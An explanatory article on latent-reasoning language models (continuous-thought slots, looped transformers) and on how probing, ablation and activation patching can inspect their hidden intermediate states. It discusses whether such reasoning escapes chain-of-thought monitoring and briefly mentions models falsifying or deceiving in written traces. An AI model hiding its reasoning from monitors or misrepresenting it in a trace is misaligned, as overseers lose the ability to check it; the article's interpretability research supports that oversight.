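# Continuous-thought slots and loop iterations as fixed places to probe and patch a model's reasoning

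## Where language models keep their intermediate reasoning

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in vectors, without writing the intermediate results as words. The vectors that hold these results are the model's latent state. Every language model does a little latent reasoning, because it runs several layers of computation between reading one word and predicting the next. Since late 2024, researchers have modified this arrangement to build models that do much more, either by feeding the model's internal state back in as its next input or by running the same layers repeatedly before each word. Latent reasoning leaves no written steps for a person to read, but it occurs at positions and times that researchers can list before the model runs, which may help them inspect it.

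### The ordinary transformer and its written trace

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns the token at each position into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at each position and adds the result back to that vector. The running totals, one vector per position, are called the residual stream.

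Positions exchange information through attention. At every layer the model stores two vectors for each position, a key and a value. A later position compares a query of its own with the stored keys and draws in the values that match best. At the top of the stack the output layer multiplies the last hidden state h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

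P(next token) = softmax(W h)

The program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A layer can attend only to what the layer below has computed at earlier positions. *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 2025) therefore describes information as moving through the network "vertically and diagonally but not horizontally". The number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it must commit to a token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) uses the usual name for this limit, depth, and describes the usual workaround, which is to let the model write down its working. Suppose a shelf holds 3 books, and Mia adds 4 and then 5 more. A model that writes "3 + 4 = 7" can read the 7 back in at the first layer and use all its layers for the second addition. The 7 is an intermediate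 value, a result the model needs on the way to the answer. The text in which it appears is the written trace, which most of the literature calls a chain of thought.

A language model's stored keys and values stay available from one step to the next, and they hold far more information than the written tokens do. One commenter on Arike's essay claimed that only the token survives each step, then withdrew the claim when another pointed to the keys and values. The sampled token is special because it is the only thing that passes from the model's last layer back to its first. The designs below let more information take that path.

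### Continuous thought

Suppose that the program, instead of picking a token, takes the last hidden state and hands it straight back as the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built a model on this principle and named it Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". A sequence position that receives a hidden state in place of a word token is a continuous-thought slot, or slot for short. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, give the recursion in a general form. Let x be the prompt, let F run the transformer and return the hidden state at the last position, and let g be a map from hidden states to inputs. Then

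h₀ = F(x), e₁ = g(h₀)

hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ), eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

At each step, the model processes the prompt and the latent inputs so far, passes its last hidden state through a function g, and appends the result as the next input. After a set number of slots, it returns to ordinary tokens and writes its answer. In Coconut, g is the identity, so the hidden state goes back in unchanged. CODI, a later model of the same family, uses a small learned network for g.

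In this loop, each slot receives the vector computed at the position before it, which for the first slot is a marker that opens the latent stretch. "The state at slot 3" can therefore mean either the vector that enters the slot or the one the layers compute there. The slots also add depth. With six slots, Coconut runs the network seven times before it can answer, six times to produce the vectors and once for the text that follows. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, that allows a chain of up to 84 layers, compared with 12 for a direct answer.

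Training is the hard part, because nobody knows what the right vector for a slot would be. Hao and colleagues train GPT-2 in stages. For arithmetic, they use GSM8k, a collection of grade-school word problems, with a worked solution for each training problem. The model first learns to write these solutions in full. In each of the next three stages, they replace one more step with two slots, starting from the first step, for a total of six slots. A last stage removes any steps that remain in longer solutions. On two logic datasets, they use one slot per step and six stages, which also gives six slots.

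Throughout training, the loss counts only the text after the slots. Gradients from that text run back through the slots, so training favours vectors that help to predict the rest of the solution. Hao and colleagues state explicitly that the loss does not train a vector to compress the step it replaced. Coconut needs the staged training: it reaches 34.1% on GSM8k with the stages, but only 14.4% with the same slots and no stages. GPT-2 without slots scores 16.5% when it answers directly and 42.9% when it writes out its working. Hao and colleagues also tried a classifier that decides when to stop, which worked about as well, but they kept the number of slots fixed because that was simpler.

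Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blame Coconut's remaining shortfall on the curriculum, since a model that forgets or half-learns one stage takes the fault into the next. CODI has a single stage, in which one network learns two tasks. As teacher, it learns to write the worked solution and then the answer. As student, it gets only the question, fills six slots and answers. A third term in the loss ties the tasks together at one position, the colon in "The answer is:". With M layers,

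L = α L(teacher) + β L(student) + γ L(match)

L(match) = (1/M) Σ |h(teacher) − h(student)|

where the sum runs over the layers at that colon, and the gradient of the matching term adjusts only the student's side. The network thus learns to arrive, by way of six vectors, at roughly the internal state that it would have reached by way of a written solution.

Shen and colleagues argue that one position is enough because a written solution affects the hidden state at the colon by adding a shift to it, which the student can learn. Their derivation drops the softmax from the attention formula, so it is better taken as a motivation than as a proof. The experiments are more persuasive. With GPT-2, CODI scores 43.7% on GSM8k, close to the 44.1% of the same model trained to write its working. Without the matching term, it scores 24.5%. It scores 31.7% if the teacher's solution keeps its last step,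 because the teacher can then copy the answer from the final line and the state at the colon no longer has to reflect the reasoning. Leaving out the learned map g lowers the score by only about a point. On a Llama model of one billion parameters, CODI is further behind the written version, at 55.6% against 61.6%. CODI is faster, however, taking 0.06 seconds a problem on GPT-2 against 0.17 for the written version, even with training solutions stripped down to bare equations.

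Neither method specifies what any particular slot should contain. Coconut's loss skips the slots, and CODI's matching term applies only after them. If a 7 turns up in the third slot while the model works on the problem about Mia's books, it is there either because it helped or by accident.

### Looped models

A looped model adds depth at each position without changing the sequence, by applying the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Each pass through the block is an iteration, called a loop in work on Ouro and a recurrence in work on Huginn. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares these two models and distinguishes them by how much of the network repeats, how often it repeats, and whether training supervises the intermediate state.

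| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.6 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Layers that run once | none | 2 at the start, 2 at the end |
| Layers that repeat | all 48 | 4 |
| Iterations | 4 | variable, about 32 on average in training |
| Layer applications per token | 192 | 68 at 16 iterations, 132 at 32 |
| What an iteration receives | the previous state | the previous state and the embedded input |
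| Training loss between iterations | at every loop end | none |
| Training text | 7.7 trillion tokens | 0.8 trillion tokens |

Ouro comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. At the end of every loop the output layer makes a prediction, and a small gate beside it estimates the probability that this is the place to stop. If ℓₜ is the prediction loss at loop t and pₜ the probability of stopping there, training minimises

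Σ pₜ ℓₜ − β H(p)

where H is the entropy of the stopping distribution. The entropy term guards against a runaway effect. Later loops predict a little better, so the gate shifts weight to them, so they receive more of the training signal and improve further, until all the weight sits on the last loop. In a second phase Zhu and colleagues freeze the rest of the model and train the gate alone, to continue where another loop would noticeably lower the loss and to stop where it would not. They had begun with eight loops, met spikes in the loss and settled on four; the 48 layers are 24 trained layers, duplicated.

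For an investigator the important consequence is that the state at each of Ouro's loop ends has to be legible to the output layer, because training scored it there. Huginn offers no such assurance. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide their model into a prelude P, a core R that repeats, and a coda C:

e = P(x), s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r

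output = C(sᵣ)

The core receives the embedded input e in every iteration. Geiping and colleagues explain this by analogy with gradient descent, which uses the data at every step. If the input entered only at the start, the final state would depend only on the starting point. Starting from a random state also discourages dependence on the starting point. They draw the number of iterations r at random for each training step, usually somewhat below the average and occasionally far above it, so that the model can run for more iterations in use than it typically did in training.

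To save memory, training sends gradients back through only the last eight iterations. Arike infers that such training cannot reward elaborate plans made in the early iterations, though he suspects the short window reflects a tight budget more than a fundamental limit. His inference needs some care because all iterations share the same weights, so updates based on the last eight also change the earlier ones.

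A model with a loop may not use it. In the second of Geiping and colleagues' three attempts at the full-scale run, the network learned early to ignore the incoming state, and its predictions were as good after one iteration as after 32. The third attempt, which used different normalisation and a lower learning rate, produced the released model. With worked examples in the prompt and strict marking, this model's GSM8k score rises from zero at one iteration to 34.8% at 32. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday plausibility, is already close to its final value after eight iterations.

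Those GSM8k scores come from a model that writes out its steps. Continuous-thought slots replace written steps, whereas a loop deepens the computation behind each token and leaves the model free to write as many tokens as before. Zhu and colleagues even release "Thinking" versions of Ouro, fine-tuned on millions of examples of mathematical, coding and scientific reasoning. In 2025, a commenter on Arike's essay asked whether a better loop would in practice lead to shorter traces or to more ambitious ones, and the published benchmarks do not settle the question.

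Coconut passes its latent state along the sequence from slot to slot, while Huginn updates its state repeatedly at one position and then starts the next token from noise. That token can access earlier positions only through their tokens and their stored keys and values. This store is larger than usual. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that standard implementations keep keys and values for every layer in every loop, so memory use and waiting time both grow with the number of loops. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token from the previous token's final state, which saved one or two iterations per token without extra training and makes Huginn similar to Coconut. Arike found this the most worrying part of their paper, but was somewhat reassured that the benchmark runs seem not to have used it.

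### Scale and deployment

These models are all small. Experiments on Coconut and CODI mostly use GPT-2 small (2019, about 124 million parameters) or a one-billion-parameter Llama, and Huginn, at 3.5 billion, is usually the largest model studied. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) goes slightly larger, reproducing both slot methods on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, while Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, mostly use a smaller CODI model with three layers. The tasks are also simple, mainly school arithmetic, modular arithmetic and artificial logic puzzles. Results at this scale can indicate what is possible in a latent state, but they are weak evidence of what happens in large models.

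As of 7 October 2026, the public evidence that any deployed frontier model reasons in latent state consists of press reports about a single system. On 1 September *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Hashim, who relays the report, quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as calling it possibly the worst development for AI safety to date, "if true". *Caution*, an opinion column in Mint, gives the reported method as recurrent depth, or looping, and cites a blog post in which OpenAI said that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model. That statement doesn't establish that Astra loops, because a reduced ability to monitor could have several causes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* is written as though latent reasoning in deployed models had already arrived.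 Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, is more careful. He files the design under "architecture rumors" and asks whether looping has anything to do with hiding a written trace, which is a fair question given how Huginn and Ouro work. Until OpenAI documents the architecture, the only looped models that outsiders can open up and test are those with public weights.

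### Four instruments

To examine a latent state, researchers must first specify its vector. Aswal and colleagues define a site in the residual stream by its layer and position. For a looped model, the iteration must be specified too, because the same physical layer runs several times. Wang and Reid number the layers from zero as if the loop were unrolled into a single stack, so layer 10 in Ouro's third loop becomes virtual layer 2 × 48 + 10 = 106.

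Adding up the 3 + 4 + 5 books on Mia's shelf can illustrate what probing and patching each do. Suppose a model with six slots answers 12, and we want to know whether its third slot holds 7, the sum of 3 and 4.

The **logit lens** applies the model's own output layer to the hidden state h at the slot, computing softmax(W h) as if the model were about to output a token. If "7" ranks near the top, the state favours that token. The method needs no training, but it works only to the extent that the state is already in a format the output layer can decode. Ouro's training enforces this format at the end of each loop, while Coconut's doesn't enforce it in the slots.

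A **linear probe** does not have that requirement. The investigator collects the states at the slot for thousands of such problems, labels each with its first sum, trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the state, and tests it on new problems. A probe can find a 7 that the logit lens misses, but it can also find a 7 that the model hasn't computed. If the slot held only 3 and 4 as two separate magnitudes, a linear probe could add them itself.

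The first two methods only read the model's state. The other two change it, so they help test whether the answer depends on what the slot holds. **Ablation** removes or neutralises something and checks whether the model still gets the 12. Aswal and colleagues delete the slots. One can also overwrite a state with zeros or an average, or remove a single direction d of unit length by replacing h with h − (h·d)d, which leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged.

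**Activation patching** replaces a state with one from another run. For example, a second problem starts with 6 books, then adds 2, then 9, so its first sum is 8 and its answer is 17. The model solves this problem again, with the state from Mia's run inserted at the third slot. If the slot carries the intermediate value, the model should continue from 7 and answer 7 + 9 = 16. If it carries only the first number, the answer should be 3 + 2 + 9 = 14. If it already carries the finished answer, the model should answer 12, and if it carries nothing that affects the answer, the model should still answer 17.

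Aswal and colleagues condense the outcome into a score. They take a clean run, a corrupted run on a different prompt, and a patched run, which is the corrupted one with a clean state inserted. With D for the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of a run's output probabilities from those of the clean run,

recovery = 1 − D(patched) / D(corrupted)

A score of 1 means the patch fully restores the clean output, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative score means it moves the output further from the clean one. The score can depend heavily on the choice of second prompt. In the example, patching in a slot that correctly carries the 7 yields 16, which is neither run's answer, so the patch may score close to 0. Liang and Pan avoid this by corrupting one input at a time. If the second problem were 2 + 4 + 5, which differs from Mia's only in the first number, the same patch would change its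 answer from 11 to 12 and score near 1.

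## What a known address gives an investigator

An investigator has to choose a site in the model before using any of these instruments. The choice looks easy in a model with continuous-thought slots, because the same number of slots follows every prompt in the same order. The iterations of a looped model also come in a fixed order. Knowing where to probe or patch is not enough, however, to show that latent reasoning is easier to inspect than written reasoning.

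### The argument and its three requirements

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model's intermediate reasoning passes through vectors at sites that an investigator can list before the model runs.
2. The answer depends on what those vectors hold.
3. The investigator can tell what they hold.
4. Therefore, by reading and overwriting those vectors, the investigator can find out how the model reaches its answers, and can change them.

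The blog post *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* gives three reasons why latent reasoning might be safer than a written trace. First, a latent vector has no human-readable version that the model could falsify to misrepresent its reasoning. Second, a model that learns to deceive in its trace might become dishonest elsewhere, and separating the reasoning from the text might reduce that risk. Third, a few vectors replace many tokens, which leaves less to interpret and makes it harder for the model to spread one idea over many positions. All three reasons depend on good tools for interpreting the vectors, and the author adds, "I still lean towards thinking latent reasoning is worse." The post's argument relies on compression, not on the fixed positions.

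*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) makes the bolder claim that latent vectors are "steerable, semantic reasoning blueprints". It reports that editing a model's stored latent states along directions found by probes improved reasoning without changing the weights. The fixed positions matter most in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, which treats each latent step as a variable in a causal model because the steps form a fixed-length sequence. The paper also describes a difficulty with these steps, which are no longer discrete or editable by a person.

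The argument thus has three requirements, which can be called location, dependence and legibility. The architecture guarantees only location. The causal model in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* shows why dependence is a separate matter. With x for the prompt, Hₜ for the latent state at step t, Y for the answer and ε for any randomness,

Hₜ = fₜ(H₁, …, Hₜ₋₁, x, εₜ)

Y = g(H₁, …, H_T, x, ε)

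The prompt x also appears in the second equation because the answer position can attend to it directly. A model can therefore satisfy both equations with a function g that ignores every H, bypassing the latent steps. Ablating or patching those steps can show whether it does. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that models could often do without their slots on logic puzzles, and they advise checking that a task needs the slots before interpreting them.

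A slot's number gives only a position. A site also has a layer, and the vector there has hundreds of dimensions. Aswal and colleagues report that a latent vector's influence varies by degree and is often concentrated in a few of its directions. An investigator who overwrites the whole vector at slot 3 and sees the answer change still has to find out which part of the vector mattered.

The research notes describe a failure to meet the legibility requirement. They report training an "oracle", a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's vectors, on the slots of a one-billion-parameter CODI model. The oracle's readings were mostly coherent but wrong. Asked what the model was thinking about, it replied with 72, the final answer to the problem. The notes attribute this to the training tasks, which all involved the final answer, so the oracle learned to predict that answer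 and little about the steps before it. The notes are self-described as unpolished and cover only one model, and a better-trained oracle might do well. But in this case, knowing exactly where every latent vector was did not make the vectors readable.

The argument for latent state would be stronger if written traces were certain to stop reflecting what models compute, because they would then be a worse alternative. Experiments on one-billion-parameter models can't settle whether that will happen, because it depends on how future models are trained.

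### Criteria that leave legibility out

In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, Seddik and Fard (2026) define what a latent representation must do to replace written reasoning. They exclude interpretability from the definition because they regard it as a property of the observer, and they note that even a representation that does its job as well as possible may be opaque to people.

Let x be the prompt, u the text that the model has written so far, v the text that follows, and T the latent representation that replaces u. Their first criterion, causality, is that the replacement leaves the model's predictions unchanged:

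P(v | x, u) = P(v | x, T)

Minimality requires T to carry as little information about the input as possible while keeping enough about the output. T should minimise I(X; T) − β I(T; Y), where I is mutual information and β sets the balance between the two terms. If the problem about Mia's books opened with a sentence about the weather, T should contain no information about that sentence. The table describes the other two criteria in words and gives the results for three trained methods. SIM-CoT extends CODI by training each latent step against the text of a reasoning step, and CoLaR trains a compressed latent chain.

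| Property | What T must do | CODI | SIM-CoT | CoLaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | replace the text without changing later predictions | yes | yes | no |
| Minimality | keep what the output needs and drop the rest of the input | no | no | no |
| Separability | differ wherever outputs differ in meaning | yes | yes | yes |
| Stability | ignore wording, and preserve the model's uncertainty between answers | yes | yes | yes |

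Seddik and Fard prove that, for a finite set of inputs, the strict forms of these four properties hold together exactly when T can stand in for the text everywhere and two contexts share a representation if, and only if, they lead to the same distribution of outputs. The strict forms are not computable on a real model, so the experiments use substitutes. For causality the substitute is

R(T) = 1 − KL(T) / KL(∅)

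where KL(T) is the average divergence from the predictions that the model makes with the written text, and KL(∅) is the divergence when the text is simply missing. A method passes if its R is closer to 1, the value for the written text, than to the value for random vectors. Three methods that feed vectors back into a model without any special training fail on all four properties. The little reasoning that they recover is about the same when the vectors come from a different question.

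CODI's pass on causality is evidence that the model depends on its latent steps as a group, but it doesn't show which slot did what. The separability score comes from a linear map that predicts an embedding of the model's output from T, so a high score means T indicates which output is coming. An investigator looking for the 7 in Mia's problem needs the intermediate steps instead.

The failure on minimality is harder to interpret. The test puts T into a prompt and asks the model to answer the question or to restate it, and the model does poorly at both. T may hold little information, or the model may be unable to use T in a kind of prompt it wasn't trained on. Either way, the result weakens the argument from compression. As Seddik and Fard point out, the number of latent steps limits how much information they can hold but not which information, so six vectors may be no easier to understand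 than thirty tokens.

### Counting the sites

How much smaller is the search, then? Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8k-Aug, a set of school arithmetic problems whose worked solutions consist of bare equations. The version with a written trace produces 29.7 tokens per problem on average. The model has 16 layers, so if each combination of position and layer counts as one site, the output contains about 475 sites. Six slots contain 96. (These figures, like the other counts of sites below, are arithmetic and come from no paper.)

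The comparison slightly overstates the slots' advantage. The 29.7 tokens appear to include the answer, since the version that answers directly writes 4.2 tokens. Subtracting those leaves 25.5 positions and 408 sites, a little over four times as many as in the slots.

The prompt positions remain in both cases. A 50-token question adds 800 sites to each side, bringing the totals to 1,208 and 896, so the written version has only about a third more. An investigator can ignore the prompt positions only after showing that the answer doesn't depend on computation done there. If the model uses a bypass route, those 800 sites are the ones that matter, and having few slots doesn't help.

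Looping instead increases the number of sites to search. A single token in Ouro passes through 192 layer applications, twice as many sites as all six slots of the Llama model. A looped model can still write a trace, and a 25-token trace in Ouro has 4,800 sites. So latent reasoning narrows the search when it uses slots, but not in general.

Slots have a larger advantage when an effect depends on several positions together. An investigator can test all 63 possible combinations of six slots, whereas twenty-five written positions have more than 33 million.

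### Patching along a written trace

A written token also has a definite position. Once a model has written "3 + 4 = 7", an investigator can change the 7 to an 8 without a probe and let the model continue. The investigator can also rerun the text and patch any layer at the position of the 7. But unlike the position of a fixed slot, this position is known only after the model has written the trace. On the next problem, the first sum may come five tokens later, or the model may spell it out in words.

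Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, deal with this by trying every token. They use Qwen2.5-0.5B and 32 arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP dataset. The model runs twice on each problem, once after an example with worked steps and once after an example with only an answer. Both examples contain the phrase "The answer is", which provides a known address, the position where the model produces a number. They then take the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between positions) at one token of the written trace and insert it at the answer position of the run without a trace. They repeat this for every head in every layer and every token of the trace.

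One of their two measures is how far a patch restores the model's preference for the right answer. If M is the score of the correct token minus the score of its strongest rival,

margin recovery = (M(patched) − M(direct)) / (M(written) − M(direct))

Patching one head at a time produced no meaningful shift, so they grouped the tokens by part of speech, chose the three most influential heads for each group and patched all the chosen heads together. This moved the output substantially towards that of the run with a trace. Activations from another problem's trace had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the shift.

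Dura and colleagues also set the chosen heads to zero while the model wrote its entire trace, and accuracy fell from 65.6% to zero. Zeroing random heads lowered it to 37.5%, but zeroing heads they had selected for their response to random activations lowered it to 12.5%, or 4 problems out of 32. Much of the damage may therefore come from disturbing sensitive parts of the network. They also describe the chosen heads as supporting several functions, including formatting the answer. The experiment shows that patching along a written trace is feasible, but it is weaker evidence about which written step carries which intermediate value.

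It is also slow, taking about 30 seconds per token position on a single graphics card. A trace of 25 tokens takes about 12 minutes, and six slots would take 3. A trace of 2,000 tokens, a modest length for a current reasoning model, would take over 16 hours. Comparing that trace with six slots is unfair, however, because nobody has shown that six slots could replace 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

The investigator of a written trace also has to decide which positions in different problems correspond. Dura and colleagues group positions by part of speech, and they accept that another grouping might rank the heads differently. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* compares written steps with six latent ones, so it cuts each written solution into at most six segments and takes the hidden state at the last token of each. Solutions with fewer steps leave gaps. Slots remove this choice because slot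 3 in one problem lines up with slot 3 in the next, though the two may not do the same work. In that paper's measurements, a written step mostly influences the step right after it, while a latent step's influence often skips over its neighbours, so the order of the slots is a poor guide to the order of the reasoning.

### Following a concept instead of a position

It is also possible to do without a known position altogether. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts in the residual stream of ordinary models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and edit them wherever they occur. Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which assumes that every layer uses the same format as the last one. For each layer ℓ they measure how a small change to the hidden state affects the final layer at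 the same position and at later ones, and average over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Norm is the model's usual rescaling before its output layer W. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that a state tends to make the model produce, now or later. Each token also gets a direction in the residual stream, along which an investigator can add or remove it.

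Between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth, these lists contain concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues then replace the spider component with an ant component at every position and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. The model's answer changes from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step prompts with randomly chosen replacements, the model gave the answer that matched the replacement in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

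The spider direction might have worked only because it already partly encoded the answer, 8. A control experiment checked this by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediates took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of its depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has.

This result considerably weakens the case for special architectures. An ordinary transformer, with no slots and no loop, holds intermediate concepts that people can read and edit to change the answer. The investigator needs only a range of layers and the name of a concept, because the edit covers every position. However, the lens in its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Swapping number words also worked poorly in a related test, which matters because slot experiments consist largely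 of arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the model handles small numbers outside the lens's directions or represents them in a form that the number tokens don't match. Still, on the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens showed Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42, then 49.

The same work shows that a word can be readable in a model without the model's output depending on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when the model only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A correct reading from a slot could likewise show something the model isn't using for the task.

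### What the slots and loops still offer

A looped model gives an investigator little extra help with location, because in Wang and Reid's unrolled numbering it is simply a deep network. Counted this way, Huginn at 16 iterations has 68 virtual layers, close to the 64 separate layers of the ordinary Qwen model they use for comparison. The numbering takes some care in practice, because a standard activation recorder attached to a repeated layer keeps only the last iteration and overwrites the others without warning. Unlike an ordinary deep network, a loop uses the same weights in every iteration, so a tool fitted to one iteration may work on others, as a lens does in Huginn.

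Slots still have a practical advantage, though a narrower one than first argued. An investigator can choose to measure slot 3 before seeing any output, repeat the measurement on ten thousand problems and average the results without having to work out which tokens correspond across problems. This makes it easier to train probes and run controlled comparisons, and it removes one opportunity to pick positions after seeing which ones give striking results. With only six positions, the investigator can also test every combination of them.

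Slots also allow finer edits than written tokens do. An investigator can only replace a written 7 with another token, but can change a slot's input to any vector, including the original with its component along one direction halved and everything else unchanged. The edited vector may be unlike anything the model received in training. If the answer then changes, the investigator has to work out whether the edit removed something the model was using or merely disrupted the computation.

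## Checking that the answer depends on the slots

The answer position can also attend to the prompt, so the model may solve Mia's problem without using the 7 that can be read from the third slot. Before reading the slots, an investigator can test whether the answer depends on them by disturbing them and comparing the answers. This takes little work because it requires no probe and no guess about what a slot contains.

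Most of these tests use GSM8k arithmetic problems and two sets of logic puzzles with invented category names, ProsQA and PrOntoQA. A ProsQA puzzle lists statements such as "Tom is a bompus" and "Every bompus is a wumpus" among many irrelevant ones, and asks which of two categories Tom belongs to. Answering takes three to six reasoning steps. A PrOntoQA puzzle asks whether a statement is true or false, which takes six steps, and has fewer misleading paths.

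### Ending the latent reasoning early

The mildest intervention is to cut the latent reasoning short. Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the end-of-latent marker after zero to five slots, forced the model to answer, and compared each answer with the one it gave after all six. They recorded how many slots the model needed before its answer stopped changing. For models with a written trace, they removed whole steps in the same way.

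On arithmetic, Coconut on GPT-2 needed an average of 69% of its slots, or about four of the six, and CODI needed 54%. On the one-billion-parameter Llama, Coconut needed 23% and CODI 38%. On the logic puzzles, CODI on GPT-2 needed 4% of its slots for ProsQA, and every other combination of latent model and puzzle set stayed below 1%. The answer to these puzzles was nearly always settled once the model had read the prompt. Models with a written trace needed between 47% and 98% of their trace tokens on the same puzzles.

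The comparison with written traces is slightly biased against the slots. The last line of a ProsQA solution names the category that is the answer, and the last line of an arithmetic solution computes the answer. A model that has learned to copy its answer from that line will need nearly the whole trace, even if it could have answered without much of the reasoning. The near-zero figures for the slots don't depend on this comparison, though. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also checked whether the slots made the model more confident on the logic puzzles. They found that the probability of the final answer was close to 1 with no slots and stayed there when slots were added.

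### Removing the slots, with matched controls

Aswal and colleagues removed all the slots from models they had trained and from two matched controls. A matched control is trained like the model under study but lacks the feature credited with the result. Coconut needs two controls, one without its fed-back states and one without its staged curriculum.

The pause-token control keeps the curriculum and the extra positions, but fills those positions with learned tokens that are the same for every problem, so nothing passes from the top of the network back to the bottom. The perturbed-curriculum control keeps the feedback, but with probability 0.3 it trains on an example from a stage other than the current one. The table gives percentage accuracy with the slots, then without them.

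| Model | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | ProsQA, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 → 7.7 | 98.0 → 97.8 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| Coconut, perturbed curriculum | 30.8 → 39.1 | 96.0 → 91.8 | 51.7 → 49.4 |
| CODI | 41.8 → 25.6 | 80.0 → 80.0 | 44.6 → 23.5 |
| Pause tokens | 26.4 → 21.4 | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.8 → 3.9 |

On ProsQA, removing the slots confirms the early-stopping result. On arithmetic, removal lowers Coconut's score to 7.7%, well below the 16.5% of a GPT-2 trained to answer directly, so it must do more than take the reasoning away. By the end of its curriculum, Coconut has long been trained on prompts followed by slots, and a bare prompt no longer resembles its training inputs. The pause-token model on Llama shows this effect more clearly, because its score falls from 26.8% to 3.9% without the extra positions even though they never held a fed-back state. A drop after removal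 therefore shows that the model needs the positions or was trained with them present, but not that the vectors fed into them carried intermediate values.

Removing the slots from the perturbed-curriculum model on GPT-2 raises its arithmetic score to 39.1%. The slots may have been doing harm, but the model may instead have switched to writing out its working, because its training kept including slot-free examples from Coconut's opening stage. That would explain why its score is close to the 41.9% of Aswal and colleagues' written-trace model. On Llama, removal lowered the score slightly, to 49.4%, but that is also near the written-trace model's 53.3%.

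The original Coconut paper by Hao and colleagues included a pause-token control and a version trained with the curriculum but no slots. On ProsQA, a GPT-2 that answers directly scores 76.7%. The curriculum alone raises this to 95.5%, pause tokens to 96.6% and fed-back states to 97.0%, so nearly all of the gain appears without feeding states back. On GSM8k, the same four models score 16.5%, 21.6%, 24.1% and 34.1%, and feeding states back produces the largest gain. The division between logic and arithmetic that later papers report was therefore already visible in 2024, although Hao and colleagues used ProsQA as their main evidence for search in latent space.

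### Replacing, perturbing and swapping

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing positions by keeping the slots and changing their contents. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced the vector in each slot with that slot's average over a validation set, which removes information specific to the current problem but keeps what is common to all problems. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 points. On arithmetic, it fell by 26.0 points for Coconut on GPT-2, 31.5 for CODI on GPT-2 and 25.0 for CODI on Llama, but only 5.8 for Coconut on Llama. When Aswal and colleagues removed the slots from their own Coconut model on Llama, accuracy fell by 21.1 points. The two Coconut models on Llama were trained separately, but if they behave alike, they benefit mostly from the extra computation the slots allow and rather little from the particular vectors in them.

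The result depends on what replaces the latent states. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, replaced all of them with averages, random noise of the same length, or zeros. For a CODI model on Llama trained on ProsQA, averages changed 0.4% of the answers, noise changed 1.4%, and zeros changed 36.9%. Zeros can change an answer simply because they are unlike anything the network has processed in those positions, so a test that used only zeros could have overstated how much the slots matter.

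A fixed filler trained for the purpose could also do better than an average. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) suggests a stricter baseline, a continuous prefix shared by all inputs, and measures how much better the model predicts when each input has its own latent vectors. These input-specific vectors brought little benefit overall on the chemistry models and tasks it covers. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) similarly reports that, in four systems that reason about images with latent tokens, uninformative replacements left performance largely unchanged and sometimes improved it slightly.

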